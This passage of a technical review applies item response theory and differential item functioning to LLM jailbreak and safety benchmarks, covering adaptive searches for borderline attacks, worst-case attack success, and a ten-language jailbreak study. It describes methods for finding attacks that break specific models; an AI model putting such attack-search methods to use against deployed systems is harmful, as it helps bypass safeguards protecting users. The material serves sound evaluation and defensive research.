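| 1 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1.00 |

The raw counts already show that a model with 43 unsafe responses is clearly less robust than a model with one. θ was supposed to separate the most robust models, but the estimates in the table do little to distinguish them. Models with one and three unsafe responses differ by 1.1 logits, with a standard error of about 1.2 for the difference. More discriminating items would not change this if the models gave the same responses, because doubling every a halves both the standard error and the distance between the models.

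The estimates near the ceiling also depend heavily on the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues used a standard normal prior, under which a θ above 6 has a probability of less than one in a billion. Their estimate is the value at which the pull of the prior balances that of the responses:

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ),

where xⱼ is 1 for a safe response and Pⱼ is the predicted chance of one. If every a were 1, an estimate of 6.06 would mean that the fitted model expected about six more unsafe responses than occurred. For a model that gave one unsafe response, it would have expected seven. A wider prior would produce a higher θ from the same responses.

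Measuring the top models precisely requires harder items. An item with a = 1 gives the most information, 0.25, when the chance of a safe response is 50%. A thousand such items at 99.9% provide about as much information as four at 50%.

### Attacks with no difficulty of their own

Wang and colleagues object that searching for harder attacks by trying to break the model under test often produces results that are specific to that model and difficult to place on a shared scale. For example, suppose nine models are equally robust (θ = 0) and an attack is tuned against one of them. The target responds safely 5% of the time, and the other eight each respond safely 90% of the time. A Rasch fit to all nine estimates the attack's difficulty as b = −1.4, which wrongly predicts that every model will respond safely 81% of the time. Fitting only the other eight gives b = −2.2, and fitting only the target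 gives b = 2.9. Collecting more responses would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the estimates closer together.

Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark has this problem. Models that were targets in its competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, and its new attacks will favor models that contestants did not target.

Publishing an attack, by contrast, can make it easier to withstand, because developers can train later models to resist it or add a filter that blocks it. Unpublished attacks stay as hard as before. Examiners have a similar problem with leaked questions, and psychometricians call such a change *item parameter drift*.

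Raw scores cannot separate drift from a real change in robustness. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-source chat models on trust benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, and nearly half of the changes were declines. Such changes can come from θ, from the items or from both. An evaluator who has kept some attacks private can begin to separate these causes. If a new model gains two logits on the published attacks but only half a logit on private ones that were equally hard for earlier models, about 1.5 logits of the gain are specific to the published set. Running the private attacks through a developer's service risks exposing them each time, so the evaluator needs a supply of new ones.

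The respondent can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one model service twice, two months apart, and its labels differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. They expected 2.0% from resampling and concluded that the model had changed. However, the judge for that benchmark was unstable, and a typical service's labels differed on 25% of items across repeated collections. The evidence for this particular change is therefore less clear than the comparison with 2.0% suggests.

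### Searching for attacks at a 50% pass rate

Wang and colleagues designed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation to find hard items while keeping a common scale. It searches for prompts that the target model answers safely about half the time, because these prompts give the most information.

1. A fixed panel of nine open-weight models answers 500 candidate items, 40 times each.
2. The evaluator keeps the items on which at least one panel model is safe between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293 items.
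3. A Rasch model fitted to the panel's responses gives each item a difficulty, which then stays fixed.
4. A new model takes an adaptive test made up of these items, which gives a first estimate of its θ.
5. If the estimate lies outside the panel's range, a search generates about 50 new items for that model. Each candidate earns a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the model's observed rate of safe responses.
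6. The panel answers the new items so that the evaluator can place them on the old scale, and the evaluator then estimates the new model's θ again.

Step 6 is the main advance over an ordinary attack search, because other models must answer each new item before it is assigned a difficulty. But the procedure still assumes that an item is equally difficult for the target and the panel. Wang and colleagues provide several ways to test that assumption.

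They first removed one panel model at a time and recalculated the difficulties. The order of the items hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.992 for harmful requests, and the θ of the removed model moved by at most 0.03 logits. The difficulties moved by a median of 0.12 logits, about three times as much as in simulations of a correct Rasch model. In each of the four categories, at least one item's difficulty moved by more than 10 logits. A likely reason is that some items were informative for only one panel model. Without that model, the remaining eight were nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe on the item, which left almost no information about its difficulty.

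They also ran the search against each panel model in turn. Since the search looks for items with a safe rate near 50%, the Rasch predictions for the model being searched against should average about 50%. On harmful requests, they averaged between 47% and 63% for seven of the nine models, but 71% for Mistral-Nemo and 83% for a small DeepSeek model. The items found against the DeepSeek model were therefore roughly 1.6 logits harder for it than its general robustness implied. A search for borderline items can find weaknesses specific to one model, just as a search for successful attacks does.

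The most demanding test used five models from families that were not in the panel. For harmful requests, three of them had θ above the panel's range of −0.76 to 1.05. Wang and colleagues estimated θ for each of these three twice, once using the new items with all the original items and once using the new items with only the original items from the adaptive test. If the scale is invariant, the two estimates should match apart from sampling error. For phi-4, they were 2.26 and 2.80, a gap about ten times its standard error. The gaps for the other two models were smaller (0.16 and 0.22 logits), and the order of the three stayed the same.

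Extending the scale upwards is also difficult because weaker panel models would rarely respond safely to the hardest attacks. The most robust of the new models, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated θ of about 3.3. On an item of that difficulty, a panel model with θ = 0 should be safe 3.6% of the time, or once or twice in 40 responses. A judge that misses 5% of unsafe responses would produce more false "safe" labels than correct ones. A panel of more robust models would help, but Wang and colleagues say their results do not establish invariance if the panel is replaced.

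Dynamic Boundary Evaluation solves much of the ceiling problem and ranks models and items in a fairly stable order, but it does not restore invariance. Its standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05 logits greatly understate the uncertainty in a new model's position on the scale.

### Average robustness and the worst case

Even on a perfectly invariant scale, θ would summarize how a model does across a pool of attacks, while a defender has to worry about the attack that works best. This would hardly matter for comparing models if the Rasch model held exactly, because a model with a higher θ would be safer on every attack, including the hardest one. But real models do better or worse on particular attacks than θ and b predict, and these differences tend to average out in θ.

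Suppose a model's robustness exceeds the difficulty of each of 1,000 attacks by 4 logits, and its log-odds on each attack differ from the prediction by a random amount that averages zero. The table shows the effect of making these differences larger.

| Standard deviation of departures | Average safe rate | Typical safe rate on the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 logit | 97% | 68% |
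| 2 logits | 93% | 8% |

Departures approaching one logit are realistic. Wang and colleagues ran their search for harmful requests against each panel model. For the items found this way, the root-mean-square difference between the Rasch predictions and the observed rates ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points across models. The median was 19 points, or roughly 0.8 logits near the middle of the curve. Because this figure includes some sampling error and the search selected borderline items, it may overstate the departures on other attacks.

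Testing more attacks widens the gap between the average safe rate and the safe rate on the worst attack. With 100,000 attacks and departures of one logit, the average safe rate would still be 97%, and the estimate of θ would be more precise. But the model would respond safely to the worst attack only about 41% of the time, and an attacker who found that attack could keep repeating it. Real attackers also look for weaknesses outside the pool, where neither θ nor b has been estimated.

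Dynamic Boundary Evaluation gives an attack that succeeds every time (p = 0) a reward of zero, the same as an attack that never succeeds. This is sensible for estimating θ, because neither attack helps to locate the model on the scale. But a security team would want to know about the first attack immediately, so it needs a separate search for the most successful attacks, with results reported for each one.

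## Differential item functioning: comparing equally robust models on one attack

*Differential item functioning* (DIF) is a failure of parameter invariance between groups of respondents. An item shows DIF between the models of two developers, X and Y, if at some level of robustness θ

P(safe | θ, developer X) ≠ P(safe | θ, developer Y).

Examiners use differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to find questions that are harder for one group of pupils, such as second-language speakers, than for equally able pupils in another group. Evaluators can use it to find attacks that work better on one group of language models than on equally robust models in another. For example, two developers' models may be equally robust overall, but one developer's models may be much more likely to comply when a request is disguised as a poem.

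Under the two-parameter model, DIF means that the item has a different difficulty or discrimination in each group. If only the difficulty differs, the gap in log-odds between X's models and Y's is

a(θ − b_X) − a(θ − b_Y) = a(b_Y − b_X),

which is the same at every θ. This is *uniform DIF*. With a = 1, b_X = 0 and b_Y = 1, models with θ = 1 respond safely 73% of the time if they come from X and 50% if they come from Y. At θ = 3 the figures are 95% and 88%, still one logit apart.

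If the discriminations differ, the gap changes with θ, and the DIF is *non-uniform*. Suppose an item has b = 0 for both developers, but a = 2 for X and a = 0.5 for Y. At θ = 1, X's models do better than Y's (88% against 62%), and at θ = −1 they do worse (12% against 38%).

### A harder attack is not the same as DIF

Two groups can have different safe rates on an item that works identically for both, because one group may be more robust. Psychometricians call a group difference in the trait *impact*. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, that equal rates don't rule out DIF either. If X's models are one logit more robust than Y's, but a certain attack is one logit harder for X's models to resist, both groups will resist it equally often.

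The effect of a perturbation is also easy to mistake for DIF. For example, the earlier story disguise raised the difficulty of a plain request from −2 to 0.5. The table shows safe rates for typical models from the two developers in three situations.

| Situation | Developer X, plain → disguised | Developer Y, plain → disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Equally robust models, disguise adds 2.5 logits for both | 95% → 62% | 95% → 62% |
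| Y's models one logit less robust, disguise adds 2.5 logits for both | 95% → 62% | 88% → 38% |
| Equally robust models, disguise adds 1 logit for X and 2.5 for Y | 95% → 88% | 95% → 62% |

Only the last situation involves DIF. DIF occurs when two groups of equally robust models respond differently to the same item, whereas a difficulty shift is a difference between two items for the same models. A disguise can therefore break nearly every model without showing DIF, or rarely work and still show a lot. In the earlier equation, γ is the shift common to all models, and δ is a particular model's response to the perturbation. DIF appears when the average δ differs between the groups.

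### Choosing the groups

An evaluator can group language models in several ways, and each grouping can reveal something different.

- Grouping by developer can reveal attacks that one company's models resist unusually well or badly. The company may have trained on those attacks or added a filter for them.
- Grouping by model family puts together models built on the same or closely related pretrained models, whoever fine-tuned them. DIF between families can reveal inherited weaknesses.
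- Grouping by training method, such as models with and without training on jailbreaks, can show which attacks the method helps against beyond its effect on general robustness.
- Grouping by the language of the prompt requires a different setup, because language belongs to the prompt and not to the model. Each model enters the data once per language, and the translations of a request count as one item. DIF then picks out requests whose safe rate changes more or less in translation than that of other requests. The cause may be a gap in safety training or a bad translation.

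These groupings overlap, so a difference between developers may come from something else. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show how large this problem can be in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small, one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, using three random seeds for each dataset. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They then sent each of the resulting 150 models about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models.

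Two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 in which jailbreaks worked on them, after correction for sampling noise. Two models pretrained separately on the same data correlated at 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered this only to 0.779. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended far more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

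Differences in attack difficulty don't explain why models from the same run are more correlated. From each model's results on 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request, Chang and colleagues subtracted the estimated strength of the template and the estimated difficulty of the request. This increased the correlation advantage of models from the same run from 0.210 to 0.525. How often a model broke, rather than which prompts broke it, depended more on the data, which accounted for 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%).

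The models were small, and the researchers measured refusal rather than whether an answer was harmful. If larger models behave similarly, DIF between two developers' models may reflect only the random seeds of their pretraining runs. To study a training method, an evaluator would have to apply it to several separately pretrained models rather than to many fine-tuned copies of one.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant grouping. Wallin and Huang describe mixture models that infer hidden groups from the responses. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that responses carry this information, since 50 random prompts were enough to identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from in 98% of cases. But a mixture model cannot establish what the members of each group have in common without outside information, such as which base model each developer used.

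### The Mantel–Haenszel test

To test for DIF, an evaluator needs to compare equally robust models. The simplest way is to sort models into bands by total test score and compare the two groups within each band. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised the calculation for this comparison in 1959 for medical studies. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, written for the Educational Testing Service.

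In a hypothetical example, each developer has 50 models in a low score band and 50 in a high one. The table shows how they respond to one disguised request.

| Score band | Developer X, safe / unsafe | Developer Y, safe / unsafe | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 2.25 |
| High | 45 / 5 | 40 / 10 | 2.25 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

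common odds ratio = Σ (safe_X × unsafe_Y / n) / Σ (unsafe_X × safe_Y / n),

where n is the number of models in a band and the sums run over the bands. Here that gives

(30 × 30 / 100 + 45 × 10 / 100) / (20 × 20 / 100 + 5 × 40 / 100) = 13.5 / 6 = 2.25.

Among models with similar total scores, the odds of a safe response are 2.25 times as high for X's models as for Y's.

The matching corrects for impact. Suppose instead that the item has no DIF, so models from both developers respond safely 60% of the time in the low band and 90% in the high band. If X has 20 models in the low band and 80 in the high band, and Y has the reverse, X's models give 84 safe responses and Y's give 66, but the common odds ratio is still 1.

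ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale, called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio).

The example item has a delta of −1.91, and the minus sign means that it favors the reference group, here developer X. ETS grades DIF as negligible if the absolute value of delta is less than 1 or if delta is not significantly different from 0. It grades DIF as large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other DIF is graded as moderate. The thresholds of 1 and 1.5 are about 0.43 and 0.64 in logits.

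The example's delta passes the 1.5 threshold. With a standard error of 0.79, delta is significantly different from 0, but its size is not significantly greater than 1, so the grade is moderate. With the same percentages, a grade of large would require about 410 models. *Differential Item Functioning*, a course chapter by Briggs, lists the size thresholds but omits the significance condition, so this item would count as large under its rules.

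*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that in educational testing, the rule for the top grade often misses DIF even in large samples. It would miss much more in a typical pool of language models. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' pool, for example, an attack that half the models resist would earn the top grade only if the observed odds ratio between the 36 Qwen models and the rest were at least about 2.8. For an attack that 95% resist, the ratio would have to be about 6.

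These calculations treat the models as independent. Suppose instead that each developer's 100 models were ten versions of each of ten base models, and that versions of the same base model had a residual correlation of 0.3, the value assumed earlier for rewordings. The evaluator could then no longer show that delta differs from 0.

Odds ratios also give little sense of the practical effect. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains that ETS uses the Mantel–Haenszel method to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the gap in percentage points over the bands. In the example, the gap is 20 points in the low band and 10 in the high band, so the average is 15.

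Briggs applies the Mantel–Haenszel method to a mathematics test that 755 female and 745 male students took. Eight of the 31 questions had raw gaps of more than five percentage points, all in favor of male students. After Briggs matched students by total score, no question had large DIF, and only two of the eight had moderate DIF. Another question, with a raw gap of only three points, had moderate DIF in favor of female students.

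With only a few dozen or a few hundred models, the bands have to be wide, so models in the same band may differ in robustness. If X's models in each band are half a logit more robust than Y's on average, an item with no DIF can have an odds ratio as high as about 1.65 and a delta as low as about −1.2. The problem is worse on safety benchmarks where most models score near the top, because nearly all models fall into one or two bands.

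Narrow bands solve the problem completely only under the Rasch model, where the total score determines the estimate of θ. Wallin and Huang note that the total score is not enough to determine θ when items differ in discrimination, and impact can then look like DIF even between models with the same score.

### Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

The Mantel–Haenszel method can also miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose the low band stays as it was, with 30 safe responses from X's models and 20 from Y's. In the high band, X's models now give 35 safe responses and Y's give 45. The two groups differ by 20 percentage points in each band, in opposite directions, and the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

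*Logistic regression* can detect both kinds of DIF. The evaluator fits three equations to the responses on one item, where S is a model's total score and G is 0 for developer X and 1 for developer Y:

1. log-odds of a safe response = w₀ + w₁S
2. log-odds of a safe response = w₀ + w₁S + w₂G
3. log-odds of a safe response = w₀ + w₁S + w₂G + w₃SG

If equation 2 fits significantly better than equation 1, the item shows uniform DIF of w₂ logits. If equation 3 fits significantly better than equation 2, the gap between developers depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform. When S is 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, w₂ is −0.81 in both the original and modified examples. The coefficient w₃ is 0 in the original example and 2.16 in the modified one, about three times its standard error.

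*Lord's chi-square*, proposed by Frederic Lord, compares the item parameters themselves. The evaluator fits an item response model to each group separately, puts the two sets of estimates on one scale, and tests whether an item's parameters differ by more than chance. With the Rasch model, the statistic is

χ² = (b_X − b_Y)² / (SE_X² + SE_Y²),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With the two-parameter model, the test considers the differences in a and b together, allowing for the correlation between their errors, and the threshold is 5.99.

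Lord's test compares the groups on θ, so it suits items of unequal discrimination, but it needs many models because it estimates the item's parameters separately in each group. If each group has 20 models and about half of them resist an attack, the attack's estimated difficulty must differ between groups by at least 1.2 logits for the difference to be significant under the Rasch model. The two-parameter version also depends on discrimination estimates, which are even less reliable in small samples.

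Evaluators with few models could instead use a method described by Wallin and Huang that fits one item response model to all the groups together and compares the groups' average residuals, so it does not need separate item parameters. Wallin and Huang also describe SIBTEST, which can test a bundle of items together. An evaluator could bundle all the requests that use the same disguise, which would reduce the noise from individual prompts. Bundling would also reduce the number of tests, and therefore the number of false positives. If an evaluator tested 500 items without DIF one by one at the 5% level, about 25 would appear to have it.

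### Which attacks count as fair

The two groups are hard to put on one scale because, once each group has its own item difficulties, the scale's zero point is arbitrary for each group separately. Adding the same constant to the robustness of all of Y's models and to the difficulty of every item for Y changes no predicted response. We therefore can't tell from the data whether Y's models are more robust or all the attacks are easier for them. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives the same result for items of unequal discrimination.

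The usual solution is to choose *anchor items*, which the evaluator assumes work the same way in both groups. The evaluator then measures DIF in the other items relative to these anchors. Wallin and Huang give a five-item example, adapted here to attacks. Three attacks are equally hard for both developers' models. The other two are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for Y's models, perhaps because Y trained on them. The table shows how much easier each attack appears for Y's models under three assumptions, and how each assumption changes their estimated average robustness.

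| Assumption | Attacks 1–3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Change in Y's average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 is fair | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attack 5 is fair | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| The differences average zero | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | +0.28 |

All three rows predict the same responses. An evaluator who wrongly picks attack 5 as the anchor will conclude that Y's models are more robust and that the three fair attacks are biased against them.

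Comparisons between attacks do not depend on the choice of anchor. In every row, attack 5 is 0.8 logits easier for Y relative to attack 1. At least one of the two attacks therefore works differently for the two developers, but we cannot tell from this comparison which one.

When nobody knows which items are fair, some methods choose the scale that minimizes the total size of the DIF. Under the Rasch model, this sets the median difference in difficulty to zero. The method gives the right answer in the example because most of the attacks are fair. If Y had trained on three of the five attacks and made each 0.8 logits easier for its models, the method would treat those three as fair and the other two as 0.8 logits too hard for Y's models.

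A common alternative is *purification*:

1. Match the models on their total score and test every item for DIF.
2. Remove the flagged items from the matching score.
3. Test all the items again using the new score.
4. Repeat until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

The procedure is circular because the matching score determines which items are flagged, and the flagged items determine the next matching score. Wallin and Huang stress that a stable set does not show that the remaining items are fair. They also warn that confidence intervals are generally too optimistic if they don't account for the same responses having been used to select the anchors. Zhang and colleagues chose anchors for ten languages with Lord's chi-square and used simulations to check whether this circularity had misled them.

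Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can reduce it when DIF is balanced between the two directions. She recommends purification when the pattern is unknown. Training on published attacks would produce DIF in one direction, so purification should help as long as the developer trained on only a minority of the attacks in the test. Briggs notes that if every item is biased against a group, no score from the same test can separate bias from impact.

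Evaluators can sometimes choose anchors using outside knowledge. Unpublished attacks are good candidates because no developer can have trained on them. Plain requests are convenient for studying disguises, since DIF then measures how much more adding a disguise to a plain request affects one developer's models than another's. But if Y has trained its models heavily on the plain requests in a well-known benchmark, those models will look robust on the anchors, and ordinary disguises will appear biased against them.

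### Model families on five capability benchmarks

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used DIF to study whether small differences on leaderboards depend on questions that favor certain model families. They analyzed responses from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and sorted the models by name into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi).

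A model family that is good at mathematics will do well on mathematics questions, which reflects ability and not necessarily DIF. To better separate the two, Zheng and Yang matched models on many abilities instead of one. They fitted between 8 and 128 dimensions per benchmark without using family labels, and chose the number by how well it predicted unseen responses. They then estimated how far each family still departed from the prediction on each question. An ability that these dimensions leave out can still look like DIF.

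They next built a shorter version of each benchmark from the half of the questions with the least DIF, using three rounds of purification and keeping the original balance of topics and difficulty. To avoid choosing questions and scoring models with the same responses, they split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They chose questions using the models from one half and scored the models from the other, then swapped the halves. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and balance.

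Overall rankings hardly changed. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the full and shortened benchmarks was at least 0.90, and at most 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But many close pairs did swap. The table covers pairs from different families whose scores on the full benchmark differed by at most one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions (median) | Difference in points |
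|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

If the full benchmark's order told nothing about the order on the low-DIF questions, half the pairs would reverse. MMLU-Pro comes close to that.

On the first four benchmarks, close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than with random questions, so some of the extra reversals come from changing the questions in this particular way rather than from differences between families. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. It also depended on how Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability. When they fitted a multidimensional item response model directly, instead of using a faster approximation,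 the excess fell from 16.9 points to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU.

The DIF was partly reproducible. Of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the accounts, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. But no family had a consistent advantage across benchmarks.

Zheng and Yang then looked for features that the affected questions had in common. They paired 250 questions that had high DIF in both halves with 250 similar questions that did not, and had two language models label all 500 without being told which had high DIF. None of the ten yes-or-no features they tested, such as whether a question involved space or time, was reliably more or less common among the high-DIF questions. The largest difference was 9.6 percentage points in one model's labels and 0.8 in the other's, and neither was statistically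 significant. Narrower features could still explain the DIF, and no human experts checked the labels. Nobody yet knows why these questions favor certain families, and Zheng and Yang caution that their results do not justify removing the questions.

None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the study provides no evidence about whether model families differ on particular attacks. Its design would also be difficult to copy with existing safety data. Splitting a pool of 192 models into two halves and five equal families would leave about 19 models per family in each half, too few to detect anything but very large differences on a single attack.

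## A full application: jailbreak prompts in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory and DIF analysis together to study one perturbation, translation. They published the study in May 2026 and revised it in August. Language models are usually expected to be least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. A high attack success rate in Swahili may mean that models refuse less reliably in that language, but it may also come from bad translations or from requests that read differently in another culture. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes.

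Its main dataset, MultiJail, starts from 315 unsafe requests in English. Native speakers translated them into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). The benchmark also includes versions with an added jailbreak instruction in English. The examples Zhang and colleagues print are direct questions without that instruction, so translation seems to be the only disguise.

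The respondents were 16 base models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Many are smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged each response safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300 responses, its labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

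### Separating the model, the request and the language

The chance of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where a is the request's discrimination, which is the same in all ten languages.

| Term | What it describes | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A configuration's robustness | 61 |
| β | A request's difficulty in English | 315 |
| γ | The shift in difficulty that all requests share in a given language | 9 |
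| δ | A configuration's own shift in a language, negative if it is less robust there | 549 |
| τ | A request's extra difficulty in a language | 2,835 |

The last term, τ, which the paper calls the cross-lingual safety gap, represents DIF. It is zero if a request becomes harder or easier in Thai by the same amount as Thai requests in general. The median size of τ is 0.46. At the average discrimination of 2.72, a gap of that size lowers the log-odds of a safe response by about 1.25, which would reduce a safe rate of 90% to 72%.

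For English, γ, δ and τ are all fixed at zero, making it the only language in which no other term can adjust θ. θ is therefore largely a model's robustness in English, although the paper describes it as language-agnostic.

The responses alone do not determine how a language's effect is divided between γ and τ. For example, adding 0.5 to the overall difficulty of Thai and subtracting 0.5 from every request's gap in Thai changes no prediction. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by holding the gaps of 40 anchor requests close to zero in every language and by using a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls most gaps almost to zero but lets a few stay large. The prior builds in the assumption that translation strongly affects a minority of requests and leaves the relative difficulty of the others nearly unchanged.

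Neither device separates γ from δ. Zhang and colleagues count a request as harder in translation only if its τ exceeds the absolute value of γ, which implies that γ is negative and that requests are generally easier to handle safely outside English. Yet the average δ is −0.26, which would mean that models are generally less robust outside English. These two effects partly cancel. Raising γ and every δ by 0.26 would remove the apparent weakness without changing any predictions, so only differences between models in δ have a clear meaning here.

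### Models that were least safe in English

Contrary to expectation, English had the highest rate of unsafe responses overall, and 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. That number stayed between 19 and 22 when Zhang and colleagues refitted the item response model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. But many of the 22 configurations are the same language model at different settings. In a separate analysis of the 16 base models, 6 were least safe in English.

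The reversal is clearest in xAI's Grok models. Those without a reasoning step gave unsafe responses to 35% of English prompts and 19% of Bengali ones, compared with 10% and 7% for those with a reasoning step. A model that cannot read Bengali would also look safe in it, so Zhang and colleagues had another language model check the Grok responses for signs that the model had not understood the prompt. Removing the responses it flagged changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

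They have no explanation for the reversal. Requests first written in English may work best in English. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, XSafety, whose creators used Google Translate, but its requests were also written in English first. The difference between developers is better evidence against this explanation, because all the models received the same prompts.

### What the largest gaps contain

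The Swahili version of a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm has the largest gap in the study, at 8.6. The same question accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. The Bengali version has a gap of 8.2, and a native speaker found that the translation is about how to warm a car. The judge labeled 57% of the responses to this version unsafe. Since advice on warming a car is harmless, either the models inferred the intended question or the judge marked harmless answers as unsafe.

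Mistranslation does not fully explain the results for the hot-wire question, though. The Thai version has a gap of 7.9, but Zhang and colleagues do not list it among the severe mistranslations. Because τ measures the distance from the English version, a request that models almost always refuse in English can show a large gap in every other language. Models may have learned to refuse requests that contain the word "hot-wire".

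The hot-wire question also distorts the results by type of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average, 4.0, but at least eight of its 18 entries are versions of the hot-wire question. Without those eight, the average would be about 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 for discrimination, which the paper gives as an example of an abstract harm with small gaps. The average for weapons is 2.7, so the pattern may still hold there.

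Native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total. The paper calls this unexpected, because native speakers are supposed to have produced the translations. Six severe mistranslations were among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. One turned a question about drugging someone's drink into a question about secretly drinking it. Another turned selling drugs to children into selling medicine.

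Across all requests, translation quality explains very little of the variance in τ. Automated quality measures correlate with τ at about −0.10, which corresponds to 1% of the variance, and native speakers' ratings correlate at only −0.01. These weak correlations are compatible with the larger gaps among poor translations, which averaged 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Poor translations made up only 4% of the total, so this difference accounts for roughly 1% of the variance.

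The 1% may still understate the effect of translation. The automated measures agree poorly with the native speakers, with average correlations of 0.09 for Chinese, 0.24 for Thai and 0.29 for Bengali. A faulty translation can also make a request harder or easier to handle safely, and these opposite effects cancel in a correlation with τ.

Cultural differences may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers examined 30 requests that had large gaps despite perfect translation ratings, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali request, for example, mentions the FBI and extradition to the United States. Five of the 12 also seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone to the native speaker. Without the same check on well-translated requests with ordinary gaps, it is hard to know whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

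Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judge caused the gaps. Two other language models scored 9,450 of the responses, and the size of τ had a correlation of only 0.10 with disagreement among the three judges. But the judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses in the 100 largest gaps and on 9.8% elsewhere, so judge error is a greater concern for the requests that an evaluator would inspect first. This check also misses any mistake that all three judges make.

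Some requests may not be harmful even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. These ratings did not correlate significantly with τ. Harmless requests matter more for β, because when a model answers one helpfully, the request looks like a difficult attack.

### How far to trust the anchors

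Ordinary purification did not work on these data. When Zhang and colleagues limited the candidates to requests with safe rates between 5% and 95%, purification rejected all of them, because a request that was stable in one language usually shifted in another. Without the limit, purification kept requests of nearly equal difficulty, and γ became almost impossible to distinguish from the average τ (an absolute correlation of 0.94).

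They instead chose as anchors 40 requests that showed relatively little DIF under Lord's chi-square, and checked them with logistic regression. The anchors showed non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for other candidates. The anchors are more stable than the alternatives, but many are not invariant.

To see how often the method picks bad anchors, Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which they knew which requests had gaps. The table shows the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had a gap.

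| Requests with a gap | Random choice | Half harder, half easier | 59% harder, 41% easier | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27% | 60% |

The method works very well when gaps in the two directions balance. When half the requests become harder and none become easier, it does worse than picking anchors at random, because it can misclassify the shifted requests as normal. The 59/41 split matches the estimates from the real data, but those estimates depend on the anchors that the simulation is supposed to check.

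All the simulations also assume that at least half of the requests have no gap in any language. Purification failed, which suggests that the real share is much smaller.

As another check, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 largest gaps under each reference language and compared the lists. The average overlap, meaning the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either, was 0.38. Two lists of 100 with that overlap share about 55 entries, far more than the three or four expected by chance. Some change is inevitable because each gap is measured from the reference. But a developer using the list to choose which translations to repair, or which prompts to train on, would make many different choices with a different reference.

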